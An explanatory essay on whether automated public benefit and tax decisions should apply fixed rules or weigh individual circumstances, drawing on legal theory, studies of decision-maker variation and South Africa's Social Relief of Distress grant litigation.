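# Fixed rules or individual circumstances in automated public decisions, and who defines success

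## Rules, discretion and automated decisions: the background

Public bodies use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, how much tax a person owes, how much care the state will fund and whom to investigate for fraud. Suppose one body pays a housing benefit to people whose income is below 1,000 euros a month. A cleaner who normally earns 881 euros a month applies in March, when a former employer also pays her 120 euros of overdue holiday pay. Her income for March is 1,001 euros, but in April it will be 881 again. What should the software do with her claim?

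The system could refuse her because 1,001 is not below 1,000. It could refer her file to an official who has the power to pay her anyway, or it could infer that the extra money will not come again and treat her as the low earner she is. Lawyers and students of public administration argued over versions of this choice long before anyone automated it, and their vocabulary is still the best starting point.

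### Rules, standards, discretion and exceptions

"Income below 1,000 euros a month" is a rule, meaning a norm whose conditions the lawmaker fixes in advance. "In reasonable need of help with housing costs" is a standard, which names a purpose or quality and leaves its application to be decided in each case. The economic analysis of law distinguishes the two by timing. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. He treats the complexity of a law as a separate question. A legislature worried about people like the cleaner could therefore write a more complex rule, such as one that averages income over twelve months or ignores single payments under 500 euros, without giving anyone discretion.

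Discretion is the legal power to choose between outcomes in a particular case. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) compares two instructions to a police officer. If she is told to ticket all drivers who exceed 55 miles an hour, and no others, she has to establish how fast a car was going, but she cannot decide what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers deserve to be let off. If she is told to "keep the peace", she decides much more.

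An exception is an outcome that departs from the rule because of the circumstances of the case. Paying the cleaner for March would be an exception. Discretion does not always involve exceptions. An official who applies "reasonable need" has discretion but makes no exception, because there is no rule to depart from.

### Why every rule fits some cases badly

Rules rely on generalisations that are, at best, usually true. The housing benefit is meant to help people who cannot afford somewhere to live, and its rule tests for a low monthly income, which usually goes with that need and is easy to check. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, as when a man with an income of 600 euros and 300,000 euros in the bank qualifies for the benefit. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose, such as the cleaner's. Schauer's example of a restaurant's "No dogs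 allowed" sign has both faults, because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs.

More detail helps only up to a point. A rule that averages income over a year would pay the cleaner, but it would refuse someone who earned well for eleven months and then lost her job. Schauer argues that even a rule that seems to match its purpose perfectly may fit badly in some circumstance that nobody imagined, or could have imagined, when it was drafted.

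On Schauer's account, whether a generalisation is a rule depends on how people treat it when it fits badly. An official who treats the 1,000-euro limit as a real rule has a reason to refuse the cleaner even though refusing her does nothing for the purpose of the benefit. Schauer calls such a rule "entrenched". An official who treats the limit as only a rule of thumb looks to the purpose of the benefit and pays her, a method Schauer calls particularistic. An official who follows an intermediate approach, "rule-sensitive particularism", asks what is best for this claimant but also weighs the value of having a rule. Schauer describes these as points on a continuum, so an agency designing software can choose from many positions between "never depart from the limit" and "ignore the limit whenever it seems wrong".

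He adds that correcting one kind of misfit may be more serious than correcting the other. Admitting the guide dog narrows the rule, which seems to assert less official power than stretching it to cover pigs, though he warns that this depends on which misuse of power one fears more. With benefits, narrowing the rule would be the harsher correction. An official who corrects over-inclusion withholds money from someone the text entitles, such as the man with savings, on the basis of the rule's purpose alone, whereas one who corrects under-inclusion gives money to someone the legislature left out.

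### One claim in four kinds of system

An agency can build the same eligibility question into software in several ways, and in each one, a choice someone made earlier determines what happens to the cleaner.

The simplest is a coded-rule system, which is software that applies conditions written by people and learns nothing from data. It grants the benefit if income is below 1,000 and refuses it otherwise. The law sets the limit, but someone designing the system still had to decide whether "income" means gross or net, this month's or last month's, regular wages or every payment received. If the income field holds only regular wages, the cleaner gets her benefit and nobody notices that there was a problem.

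Systems of this type already decide cases on a very large scale. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands computers decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014, in a scheme with just under two million claimants, and that they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people submit each year. The paper stresses that these programs only calculate and do not learn or analyse. They are still hard to inspect, because they had grown over many years and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the administrative process around them. Agencies also take figures from one another, sometimes without a shared definition, as long as the figures mean roughly the same thing. The cleaner's 1,001 might come from an employer's payroll package whose makers knew nothing about housing benefit. Some of the Dutch systems could not delete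 a wrong entry once other decisions relied on it, so staff could only attach a note that it was inaccurate.

A points score also consists of conditions that people wrote, but it lets one fact make up for another. For example, an agency might give four points for an income below 1,000, two for an income from 1,000 to 1,299, two for each child and three for rent arrears, and pay the benefit from six points upwards. With one child, the cleaner scores six in February. Her holiday pay lowers her score to four in March, so she loses the benefit. If she is also behind with her rent, she scores seven in March and receives it. People choose which facts earn points, how many points each earns, and what the pass mark is.

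A predictive model uses past cases to estimate something about a new one. The agency might train it on old files to estimate the chance that an applicant will fall behind with the rent within six months, and then pay everyone whose chance is 30% or more. One euro hardly changes that estimate, so the cliff at 1,000 disappears, but a new one appears at 30%, and an applicant at 29% is in the cleaner's old position. If the files have no field for one-off payments, the model also cannot distinguish the cleaner from someone whose pay has risen permanently. People chose the cut-off, the training files and the outcome to predict. Whether missed rent is a fair stand-in for need is a large, separate question.

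A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read the policy and the whole case file, including the employer's letter about the holiday pay, and state a decision with reasons. It can take the letter into account even if nobody foresaw holiday pay when writing the policy. People now shape the decision largely through the wording of the policy and of the instructions. "Apply the limit strictly" and "disregard income that will not recur" point to opposite results on the same file. In child welfare, however, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models on their own do not replicate the back-and-forth, procedural way in which caseworkers reach decisions. The paper also notes that most welfare systems lack the resources to build AI tools and often buy them from private companies, under contracts that can make it hard for staff to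 learn how a model works. Someone outside the agency may therefore have written the instruction that decides a case.

### How discretion moved from front-line staff to designers

The classic account of who makes policy in practice is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. It describes welfare workers, police officers and others who deal with citizens face to face and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. They never have enough time or money for their cases, so they develop routines. Lipsky claimed that these routines, taken together, are the public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

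*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened next in large agencies through the history of Dutch student grants. Officials at the grants department once judged each student individually. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls smaller grants than boys, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

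Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. In this arrangement, known as screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle cases, but through a screen that leaves them little to decide. The officers remained formally responsible for decisions that they made in practice by pressing a button. Such decisions belong with automated decisions in the full sense, meaning those that software makes, or determines so far that the official adds nothing to the outcome.

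Under a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student filed an objection. From the late 1990s, applicants began to enter their own data, and the typists also started to disappear. This process ends in a system-level bureaucracy, where no employee normally handles individual cases. The remaining staff build and link the systems, manage production, work on the help desk or deal with complaints.

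Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a central information system. Cameras came to record most speeding, fines became fixed, and the reduction for a missing sign disappeared. The computer alone does not explain its disappearance, because the law no longer allowed the reduction either.

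Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation shifted discretion to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who settle vague terms, choose definitions and decide which databases to connect. In the student grants system, they coded their reading of the travel expenses scheme into the software, which applied it to everyone until an administrative court rejected it. A mistaken definition in the software affects every applicant it covers, so it can wrong more students than a biased officer who handles only his own list.

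The 2002 article's claim applied only to agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and it predicted that the change would come most easily where the law has an if/then form. Laws that only list interests for an official to weigh were much harder to program. Language models make the if/then form less necessary because they can take a standard as it is written, but that does not mean they apply it well.

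In their later study, Zouridis and colleagues added data analysts to the people with discretion. Analysts search the records for patterns and suggest which cases deserve a closer look, although a minister or senior manager must still approve any new application. Software now also largely determines which cases get human attention. The Dutch tax authority's system sets a return aside for an official when it matches a fraud-risk rule, and the child benefit system does so when, for instance, a case has an international element and the data are incomplete. The cleaner's income of 1,001 euros would trigger neither kind of check, so the case would be processed as routine.

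In 2018 Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital Discretion*, concluded from the research to date that the scope of street-level bureaucracy was shrinking. The literature has grown quickly since, and Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, reviewed 168 articles. The most recent review, Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026), compared sectors using 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025. It found that automation cut discretion most in employment services, where decisions were already standardised. Welfare agencies kept more human involvement, and police officers worked much as before. The finding about the police rests on one study, while thirteen studies concern welfare and public health, and all but two of the 21 come from Europe, the United States or Australia. The evidence is still enough to show that automation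 does not eliminate front-line judgement everywhere.

Where officials can still use judgement, their decisions also follow patterns. Pokharel and Das (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model front-line staff as people who must ration their departures from policy over a fixed period. The best strategy in the model is to override the recommended result only when the gain to the client exceeds a threshold that shifts with the situation. In records from a homelessness service, they found that overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. This finding is descriptive, and more urgent cases may arrive on Mondays. But it suggests that whether an official makes an exception for the cleaner could depend partly on the date.

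### Two questions and three positions

The cleaner's case raises the separate questions of how far a decision system should adapt to the individual and who defines a good result. The answers can vary independently, though people often treat the questions as one. For example, a parliament can set the purpose of a very flexible system, and a software supplier can in effect set the purpose of a very rigid one.

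Someone has to define success by stating, in law, policy or code, what a decision system is meant to achieve and how to measure it. Refusing the cleaner is correct if success means that no money goes to anyone above the limit, but probably an error if it means that people on low pay keep their homes. A Danish study suggests that officials do not always think this through. For *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2022) interviewed 43 policymakers and practitioners and compared the use of automation in four policy areas. He concluded that automated decisions tend both to support and to undermine good administration, and that practitioners were not aware enough of how widely the effects reach. He also found that the harms seemed to arise by themselves, while the benefits seldom did.

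The debate has three main positions on how far the system should adapt to individual circumstances. Supporters of fixed rules would refuse the cleaner, like anyone else at 1,001 euros, because they think equal treatment and predictability justify some harsh results. Supporters of human judgement would let an official pay her, because the people who write rules cannot foresee every claimant's circumstances. Supporters of machine judgement would let an AI system weigh the holiday pay along with everything else in her file, because it could examine every claim this closely and more consistently than a large staff could.

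## The case for applying fixed rules to everyone alike

Refusing the cleaner looks hard to defend, since paying her for March would serve the benefit's purpose. Supporters of fixed rules can concede this, because their argument is about what happens when officials are allowed to make such exceptions in thousands of cases.

### Accepting some mistakes to prevent others

Officials who are allowed to depart from a rule will sometimes do so wrongly. An official who correctly sees that the cleaner's holiday pay will not recur may also wrongly believe a claimant who describes a quarterly bonus as a one-off. An agency therefore has to compare the mistakes caused by applying the rule where it fits badly with the mistakes officials would make in trying to correct for that. To weigh them, Schauer would multiply how often each kind occurs by how much harm it does.

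Schauer asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that will probably make six mistakes in a thousand cases to one that will probably make ten. If it is not, nobody can refute the better procedure by pointing to one of its six mistakes, and the cleaner's case may be one of them. He compares that argument to seeing a double six on the first throw of the dice and concluding that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

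This reasoning leads to what Schauer calls the asymmetry of authority. Suppose the official handling the claim has considered everything, including the value of having a rule, and is convinced that the cleaner should get her money. Schauer grants for the sake of argument that refusing would be irrational, and perhaps immoral, for this official. But the agency still has good reason to stop all its officials from making exceptions, including the one who is right, if it expects them to make more mistakes with that freedom than without it.

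An agency that wants human staff to apply fixed rules has to persuade them to do so even against their own judgement. Schauer doubts that organisations will punish someone whose breach of a rule turned out well. He suggests very severe penalties for breaches that turn out badly and none for the rest, so that officials break a rule only when they are nearly certain the result will be good. A coded-rule system needs neither persuasion nor penalties, because it can be built without the option to depart from the rules.

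But Schauer finds that rules in American law usually have presumptive force. A judge follows the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and checks only briefly for such a reason instead of reopening every case. A program that compares 1,001 with a limit of 1,000 also leaves out this check.

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) also defends rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers, an argument that does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. For example, the US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might correctly conclude that thirty-five would now serve the original purpose better, but it would still have no authority to apply thirty-five, because the power to apply a rule does not include the power to revise it. On this view, an official who pays the cleaner spends public money that the legislature did not authorise, even if the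 legislature would have approved the payment.

Schauer says that whether rules are good to have depends on the officials, the institution, the country and the period. He has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials err, and his figures of six and ten are only illustrations. The argument about mistakes therefore needs evidence of how officials actually decide.

### Cost, predictability and equal treatment

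Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for the official who applies them and for the person trying to work out how they apply to her. A larger number of cases therefore tends to favor rules.

Suppose that a rule costs 400,000 euros to research and draft and 5 euros per claim to apply, while a standard costs 50,000 euros to draft and 75 euros per claim to apply. The rule costs 350,000 euros more at the start but saves 70 euros per claim, so it becomes cheaper after 5,000 claims. A housing benefit with 100,000 claims a year passes that point within weeks. A fund for the victims of a rare industrial accident may never reach it, and if the victims' situations vary widely, the rule would also cost more to draft because the drafters would have to foresee them. These figures assume that a person applies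 the standard, and the calculation would change if software could apply it well for a few cents.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a norm if they can easily find out what it requires. The cleaner can look up the 1,000-euro limit and ask her former employer to pay the 120 euros in two halves. Her income would then be 941 euros in both March and April, and she would keep her benefit. Under "reasonable need" she would have to guess what an official might think. However, a well-paid contractor with a good accountant can do the same. This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Schauer considers the virtues of predictability real in some cases but "often overstated", and he relies little on them.

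Many supporters care more about equal treatment. Under a fixed rule, two claimants with the same recorded facts get the same answer, whichever office or official handles the claim. The Australian department responsible for aged care cites consistency as its reason for not letting assessors change its software's result. A fixed rule can also protect claimants from prejudice and favouritism. The Dutch grants officers who gave girls less money could not have done so under a rule that did not mention sex.

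### How much officials differ on similar cases

Two officials seldom decide the same claim, so researchers have to measure their differences indirectly. Raw approval rates can mislead because officials may hear different mixes of cases. *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, from TRAC, a US research organisation that analyses government records, reports that Chinese asylum seekers succeed in more than 65% of cases and Mexicans in only 15%. A judge who hears many Chinese applicants will look generous for that reason alone. The comparison is much fairer within a court that assigns its cases at random. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* explains that each judge who hears enough cases in such a court receives an equivalent mix. Differences in their grant rates must come from something other than the merits of the cases.

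The best figures on benefits concern disability insurance in the United States. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) matched applications to the examiners who decided them and used the differences between examiners to estimate how the benefit affects employment. This method works only if some examiners are more generous than others towards similar applicants.

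ThinkAdvisor's *RAND Analyst* (2012) reports that, after adjusting for applicants' age, type of health problem and other characteristics, Maestas found that examiners' approval rates typically differed from the average by about 6 percentage points (one standard deviation). Out of every 100 similar applicants, at least 12 would get the benefit from an examiner 6 points above the average but not from one 6 points below it. The true number may well be higher, because two examiners can approve the same share of applicants and still choose different people. But the adjustment covers only what the records contain, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the applicants.

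Appeals do not remove the variation. *Social Security Disability*, a conference paper from the US Government Accountability Office, examined decisions by the roughly 1,500 judges who hear disability appeals. It found that their decisions still differed when certain characteristics of the claimants, judges and hearing offices were held constant.

Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, found that discretion in disability insurance decisions benefited lower-wage applicants on average, but also exposed them to more risk from the luck of which assessor they got. A supporter of fixed rules can reasonably reply that if low-wage applicants deserve more generous treatment, the legislature should write that into the law so that all of them receive it.

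### Do officials already follow rules of their own?

Officials who differ from one another may still each decide consistently. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, a promise to return to court, or required a bond secured by money. The researchers modelled each magistrate with a small decision tree, which sorted each defendant using at most five yes/no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions.

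That result overstates how well the trees match the magistrates' decisions, because before fitting them the researchers removed about 18% of the cases, those that none of their good small models could predict. For the magistrate labelled Judge 4, the best model before the removal matched 66% of decisions, while the tree fitted afterwards matched 92%.

The researchers justify the removal by reporting that they manually checked 100 of these cases and traced all of them to errors on forms, missing information about matters outside the county, or details that the magistrate knew and the dataset lacked. In one pair of cases, both defendants faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and did not get one. The paper classes such cases as noise,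 even though the magistrate was responding to how serious the assault was. A fixed rule that used only the recorded fields would have treated the two men alike.

Manchanda and colleagues also paired similar cases and found that the outcomes matched in 76% of pairs when the same magistrate had decided both, and in about 55% when two different magistrates had. Across the dataset, magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, and two magistrates who each refused at that rate without opening a file would agree about 71% of the time. The right comparison is therefore 71%, not the coin toss implied by the paper's description of 55% as close to random guessing. Even the 76% is only slightly higher than that. An average as low as 55% probably means that some magistrates release far more people than others.

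The models of Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. Whether the defendant was African American was among the fifteen most informative facts for 12 of the 21 magistrates. Race may stand in for something missing from the data, so this does not prove that those magistrates decided by race. But with a written rule, anyone could check whether race counted.

The study helps the case for fixed rules, although it does not recommend replacing magistrates and insists that people remain available to handle unusual cases and wrong data. If most magistrates already follow something like a rule, defendants in Houston face 21 private rules, and chance may determine which one applies.

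A single public rule can be worse than discretion, however, as it was in Harris County. Until a court-approved settlement in 2019, a rigid schedule there tied release to the ability to pay. The schedule left little room for variation between magistrates, but it consistently led to the wrong decision for poor defendants, and large numbers of them stayed in jail.

### Why the comparison depends on how error is counted

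Statisticians call these two kinds of failure bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average decision and the right one, and variance is how widely decisions scatter around their average. Noise, the unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, adds to variance.

Take a woman who needs 22 hours of care a week, and three officials who would give her 16, 20 and 24 hours. Their average is 20, so the bias is minus 2 hours. Their errors are minus 6, minus 2 and plus 2. Squared, these come to 36, 4 and 4, which average 14.7. The squared bias, 4, plus the variance, 10.7, gives the same figure. This is always so:

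**mean squared error = bias² + variance**

This is because each official's error is the bias plus that official's distance from the average. When we square and average the errors, the terms that multiply the two together cancel out, because distances from an average always sum to zero.

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time someone applies it to the same recorded facts, so its answers for a given person have no variance and all its error is bias. Officials with no bias can still do worse than the rule, because the variance in their decisions adds to their error.

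In an invented care programme, a fixed rule gives 90% of people the right number of hours and is 10 hours wrong for the other 10%. The squared error is 0 for the first group and 100 for the second, so the rule's mean squared error is 10. Officials who decide case by case are right on average for every person, but their decisions have a standard deviation of 4 hours. Their mean squared error is therefore 4 squared, or 16, which is worse than the rule's. The two errors would be equal if the officials reduced their standard deviation to about 3.2 hours, or if the rule were 10 hours wrong for 16% of people instead of 10%.

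Now suppose the agency cares only about errors of 10 hours or more, because someone who is that far short cannot manage at home. The rule makes such an error for 10% of people. For the officials, 10 hours is 2.5 standard deviations, so if their errors follow a normal distribution, they make an error that large for about 1.2% of people. The officials now do much better, with about 12 serious errors among 1,000 people, compared with 100 under the rule.

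| How the agency counts error | Fixed rule | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 10 | 16 |
| Average size of the error | 1 hour | 3.2 hours |
| People within half an hour of the right figure | 90% | about 10% |
| People wrong by 10 hours or more | 10% | about 1.2% |

The rule and the officials are the same in every row. Mean squared error already penalizes one 10-hour error as much as a hundred one-hour errors. Whether that is severe enough depends on what ten missing hours do to a person, which is a question about care and can't be answered with statistics. That effect is also the "harm" in Schauer's calculation, so six mistakes in a thousand are better than ten only if the six are not much worse.

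The table also doesn't show who bears the errors. The rule fails the same people every year, whereas an official's mistake may go the other way at the next assessment. But the rule's failures form a pattern, so an agency that looks for them can amend the rule. A random error in a single decision is much harder to detect.

The disability and bail studies measure variation between decision-makers, but not how badly a fixed rule would have fitted the same applicants and defendants. They are strong evidence that noise is large enough to matter, but much weaker evidence that any particular rule would do better.

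### Who chose the threshold

Someone had to choose the limit of 1,000 euros, so some supporters are wrong to claim that fixed rules take discretion out of public decisions. Suppose a limit of 1,000 wrongly refuses 300 people in need and wrongly pays 500 who are not, while a limit of 1,100 would wrongly refuse 100 and wrongly pay 1,200. The legislature has no rule for deciding which is better. As Schauer observes, making rules is mostly a matter of judgement, politics and morality, not of applying other rules. Choosing a row of the table above as the official measure of error is the same kind of decision, but far fewer people are likely to notice it.

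Fixed rules also leave assessors some discretion in establishing the facts. A care rule may award five hours to anyone who cannot wash without help, but an assessor has to decide whether a man who manages on good days meets that test. An assessor who feels sorry for him can record that he does. Garcia-Gomez therefore concludes that rule-based evaluation can reduce the variation in disability awards but not eliminate it.

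A better version of the claim is that the people who set the limit do so before they know who will apply, so they cannot use it to favour a friend or to punish the cleaner for being rude. They also set it once, in a form that others can examine. Manchanda and colleagues argue that a public, understandable formula is easier to check for bias, and to correct, than the judgement of many separate people. They are right, but only if the agency publishes the formula that the software really uses, including its definition of income. A fixed formula also gives no protection against prejudice towards a group. A legislature can disadvantage people with irregular work, without knowing any of their names, by counting every payment in the month it arrives.

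Amending the rule would correct the cleaner's case and every similar one, but someone also has to notice the problem. An official who meets claimants like her will hear about the holiday pay. If software processes her refusal as routine, the people who write the rule have no reason to review it.

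## The case for weighing each person's circumstances

Supporters of individual judgement would not make the cleaner wait for an amendment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Lawmakers write rules for typical cases.
2. Some people differ from the typical case in ways that matter to the rule's purpose.
3. The state owes each person a decision that fits that purpose.
4. Someone must therefore have the power to depart from the rule.

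Supporters of fixed rules think that when a rule fits someone badly, as it does the cleaner, the state owes her only a carefully chosen rule and the same treatment as everyone else, and that she has had both. They can also argue that a bad fit doesn't require a power to depart from the rule, because the legislature could rewrite it instead.

### Equity as a correction of law

Aristotle deals with both points in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that all law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The lawmaker provides for what usually happens, knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for this, because human affairs vary too much for a general rule to fit every case. In such a case, equity means correcting the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have decided with the facts in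 view. He compares equity to the lead strip that builders on Lesbos used for measuring, which bent to the shape of the stone.

Equity in this sense is a form of justice, not mercy. If the legislature would also have paid the cleaner, an official who pays her is not doing her a favour. Equity would still be needed if the rule were rewritten, because the new rule would also be general, and it would come too late to help with her March rent.

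The test also limits what officials may do. Someone with a steady income of 1,050 euros has no claim in equity, however short of money he is, because the legislature had people like him in mind when it set the limit at 1,000.

The weak point is having to guess what the legislature would have said. The legislature might have considered holiday pay and decided to count it anyway, to keep the benefit cheap to run. If nobody recorded its intention, two officials may guess differently, which brings back the noise that fixed rules remove.

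### The right to be an exception

Aristotle was writing about laws, but predictive models also generalise. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that nobody should presume a model suits a particular person, even if the model is highly accurate. Accuracy is an average, so a model that is right about 95% of applicants may still be wrong about nearly everyone with an unusual work history.

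They describe several ways a person can become an exception. People like her may be rare in the training data, or the model may be too simple to capture how the facts of her case combine. The agency may use the model on a different population from the one it was trained on. Or the model may lack the information that sets her apart, such as the fact that the cleaner's holiday pay was a one-off. The agency cannot list the exceptions in advance; if it could, it would correct the model for them.

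People also make mistakes, but different people make different ones, so a job applicant misjudged by one employer may impress the next. When many agencies use the same model, it can wrongly refuse the same person every time. Later models may then learn from those refusals and repeat them.

Cen and Raghavan ask the decision-maker to consider first how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the harm would be small, a cursory look is enough. If it would be serious, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and inflict the harm only once confident that she is not.

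That confidence depends partly on individualisation, which is how much relevant information about the person the model uses. More information usually helps, but it also leaves fewer past cases to compare the person with. Suppose an agency has 10,000 old files. Five yes/no facts would divide them into 32 groups of about 312 people each. Ten would produce 1,024 groups of about ten, so the model would compare the cleaner with people much more like her, but with far fewer of them.

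Some uncertainty remains however much data a model has. Cen and Raghavan separate epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing available at the time could reduce. Their extreme example is a proposal to confine a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Even if the model used every fact that exists on the day of birth, confinement would be indefensible, because so much of what will shape the child has not happened yet.

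Before applying a model to anyone, the decision-maker would have to do three things:

- assess the harm the decision could do;
- justify how individualised the model is, for instance by reporting its inputs and testing it on more than overall accuracy;
- show that the decision takes the remaining uncertainty into account or, if an official decides, that the system communicates it to that official in a useful form.

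This right concerns how a decision is made, not whether it is correct. Sentencing defendants by coin toss would violate it even when the sentence was right, but a careful process can make a mistake without violating it. A claimant therefore cannot overturn a refusal merely by saying she is an exception.

Cen and Raghavan leave open how to measure harm and how much certainty is enough. A simple calculation shows what an agency would have to settle. Let *p* be the chance that a claimant is entitled to the money, *H* the harm of wrongly refusing her and *C* the harm of wrongly paying her. Refusal does less expected harm only if *p* × *H* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

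**p < C / (C + H)**

If a wrong refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrong payment, the agency should refuse only when the chance that the applicant is entitled is below 10%. If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 50%. The cut-off is easy to calculate once somebody has decided how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrong refusal that leaves a family without food.

### Does every judgement about a person generalise?

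The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues more directly for keeping people involved. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), he defends individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A predictive model cannot do this because it works by generalising from earlier cases. Binns thinks human judgement can serve this ideal, though he accepts that doing so may conflict with consistency.

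The obvious reply is that people generalise too, as Schauer argues at length in a later book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). An official who believes the letter about the cleaner's holiday pay assumes that employers seldom invent such things. If he expects her income to fall again in April, he is relying on what usually happens when someone leaves a job. Nobody could decide her claim without generalisations like these.

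I expect few defenders of individual justice to abandon the ideal at this point, and they don't need to, but they do have to replace its definition. The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a better one in *"We Are All Different"* (2011), where treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By this standard, software that ignores the employer's letter fails to treat the cleaner as an individual, and so does an official who never opens it. The ideal becomes a matter of degree and no longer favours human decision-makers by definition.

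She should also be able to add a fact that nobody thought to ask for. Cen and Raghavan point out that a judge who learns late in a case that the defendant has dependants can take it into account, while most predictive models accept only a fixed list of inputs. A language model that reads the whole file has no such list, so this is an argument against software with fixed inputs.

Another objection, made by Cen and Raghavan, is that a college that rejects an applicant because similar students did badly holds her responsible for what other people did, although she might have done better. This objection matters most when an agency predicts how someone will behave. Many benefit decisions depend instead on what has already happened, such as whether a payment was wages or a loan. The claimant often knows the answer, so asking her can remove uncertainty that no amount of data about other people would.

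### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows what can go wrong when nobody asks about applicants' circumstances. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the covid pandemic, for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It now pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to some eight million people. Applicants must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as not receiving "income or financial support", with a threshold of 624 rand a month, but the regulations do not say what counts as income or financial support.

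From April 2022 people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency automatically checked their bank accounts and several government databases, and counted the deposits it found as financial means. In an opinion piece for Daily Maverick, two lawyers involved in the later appeal describe an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The deposits appear in her account, and the agency rejects her application without giving her a chance to explain them.

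Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court, arguing among other things that the checks double-counted transfers within a household. If a woman earns 700 rand and passes 650 of it to her brother, each of their accounts has received more than 624 rand, although the two have only 700 rand to live on.

Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, agreed with the government that a scheme paying out public money needs safeguards. But he held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, that "financial support" means support the person has a right to from the state or from someone with a duty to provide it, and that one-off payments are neither. He found that the government had read these terms more broadly to save money by reducing the number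 of recipients, which violated the constitutional right to social assistance.

The judge also rejected the online-only rule, noting that many poor people have no smartphone or internet access. The government had suggested they could borrow a phone from a friend or their chief. The court also found the bank and database checks unlawful, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). But Twala upheld two questions on the application form that ask how applicants get basic necessities and how much money they received last month, including gifts. He saw nothing wrong with asking about a gift as long as the agency did not then count it as income.

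On this reading the cleaner's holiday pay would probably not count either. Twala read the rule in the light of its purpose, much as Aristotle recommends, but he applied that reading to every applicant and gave officials no power to ignore the 624-rand threshold. The corrected rule requires more attention to individuals than the old one, because a deposit of 650 rand looks the same whether it is a wage or a collection for a funeral. The case is therefore better evidence that an agency must find out about people's circumstances than that officials must be free to depart from rules.

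The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is harder to establish. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), whose author works for an organisation that joined the appeal as a friend of the court, links the new digital process to the fall in recipients to 5.6 million in 2022. But the judgment's figures suggest more than one cause. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied. The new regulations had also cut the income threshold from 595 rand to 350 rand.

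By March 2023, with the threshold at 624 rand, the agency was approving only 59% of 14 million applications. That figure does not show how many of the other applicants qualified. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the campaigners told the court the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33%. That rate comes from one side of the case and concerns the databases, not the reading of bank deposits.

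### The government's appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that counsel for the Treasury said no system handling millions of applications is perfect and "some compromises have to be made". He argued that the High Court had not properly assessed the evidence on public finances and had paid too little regard to the separation of powers in directing government spending. Carrying out the High Court's orders could cost between 93 and 139 billion rand a year.

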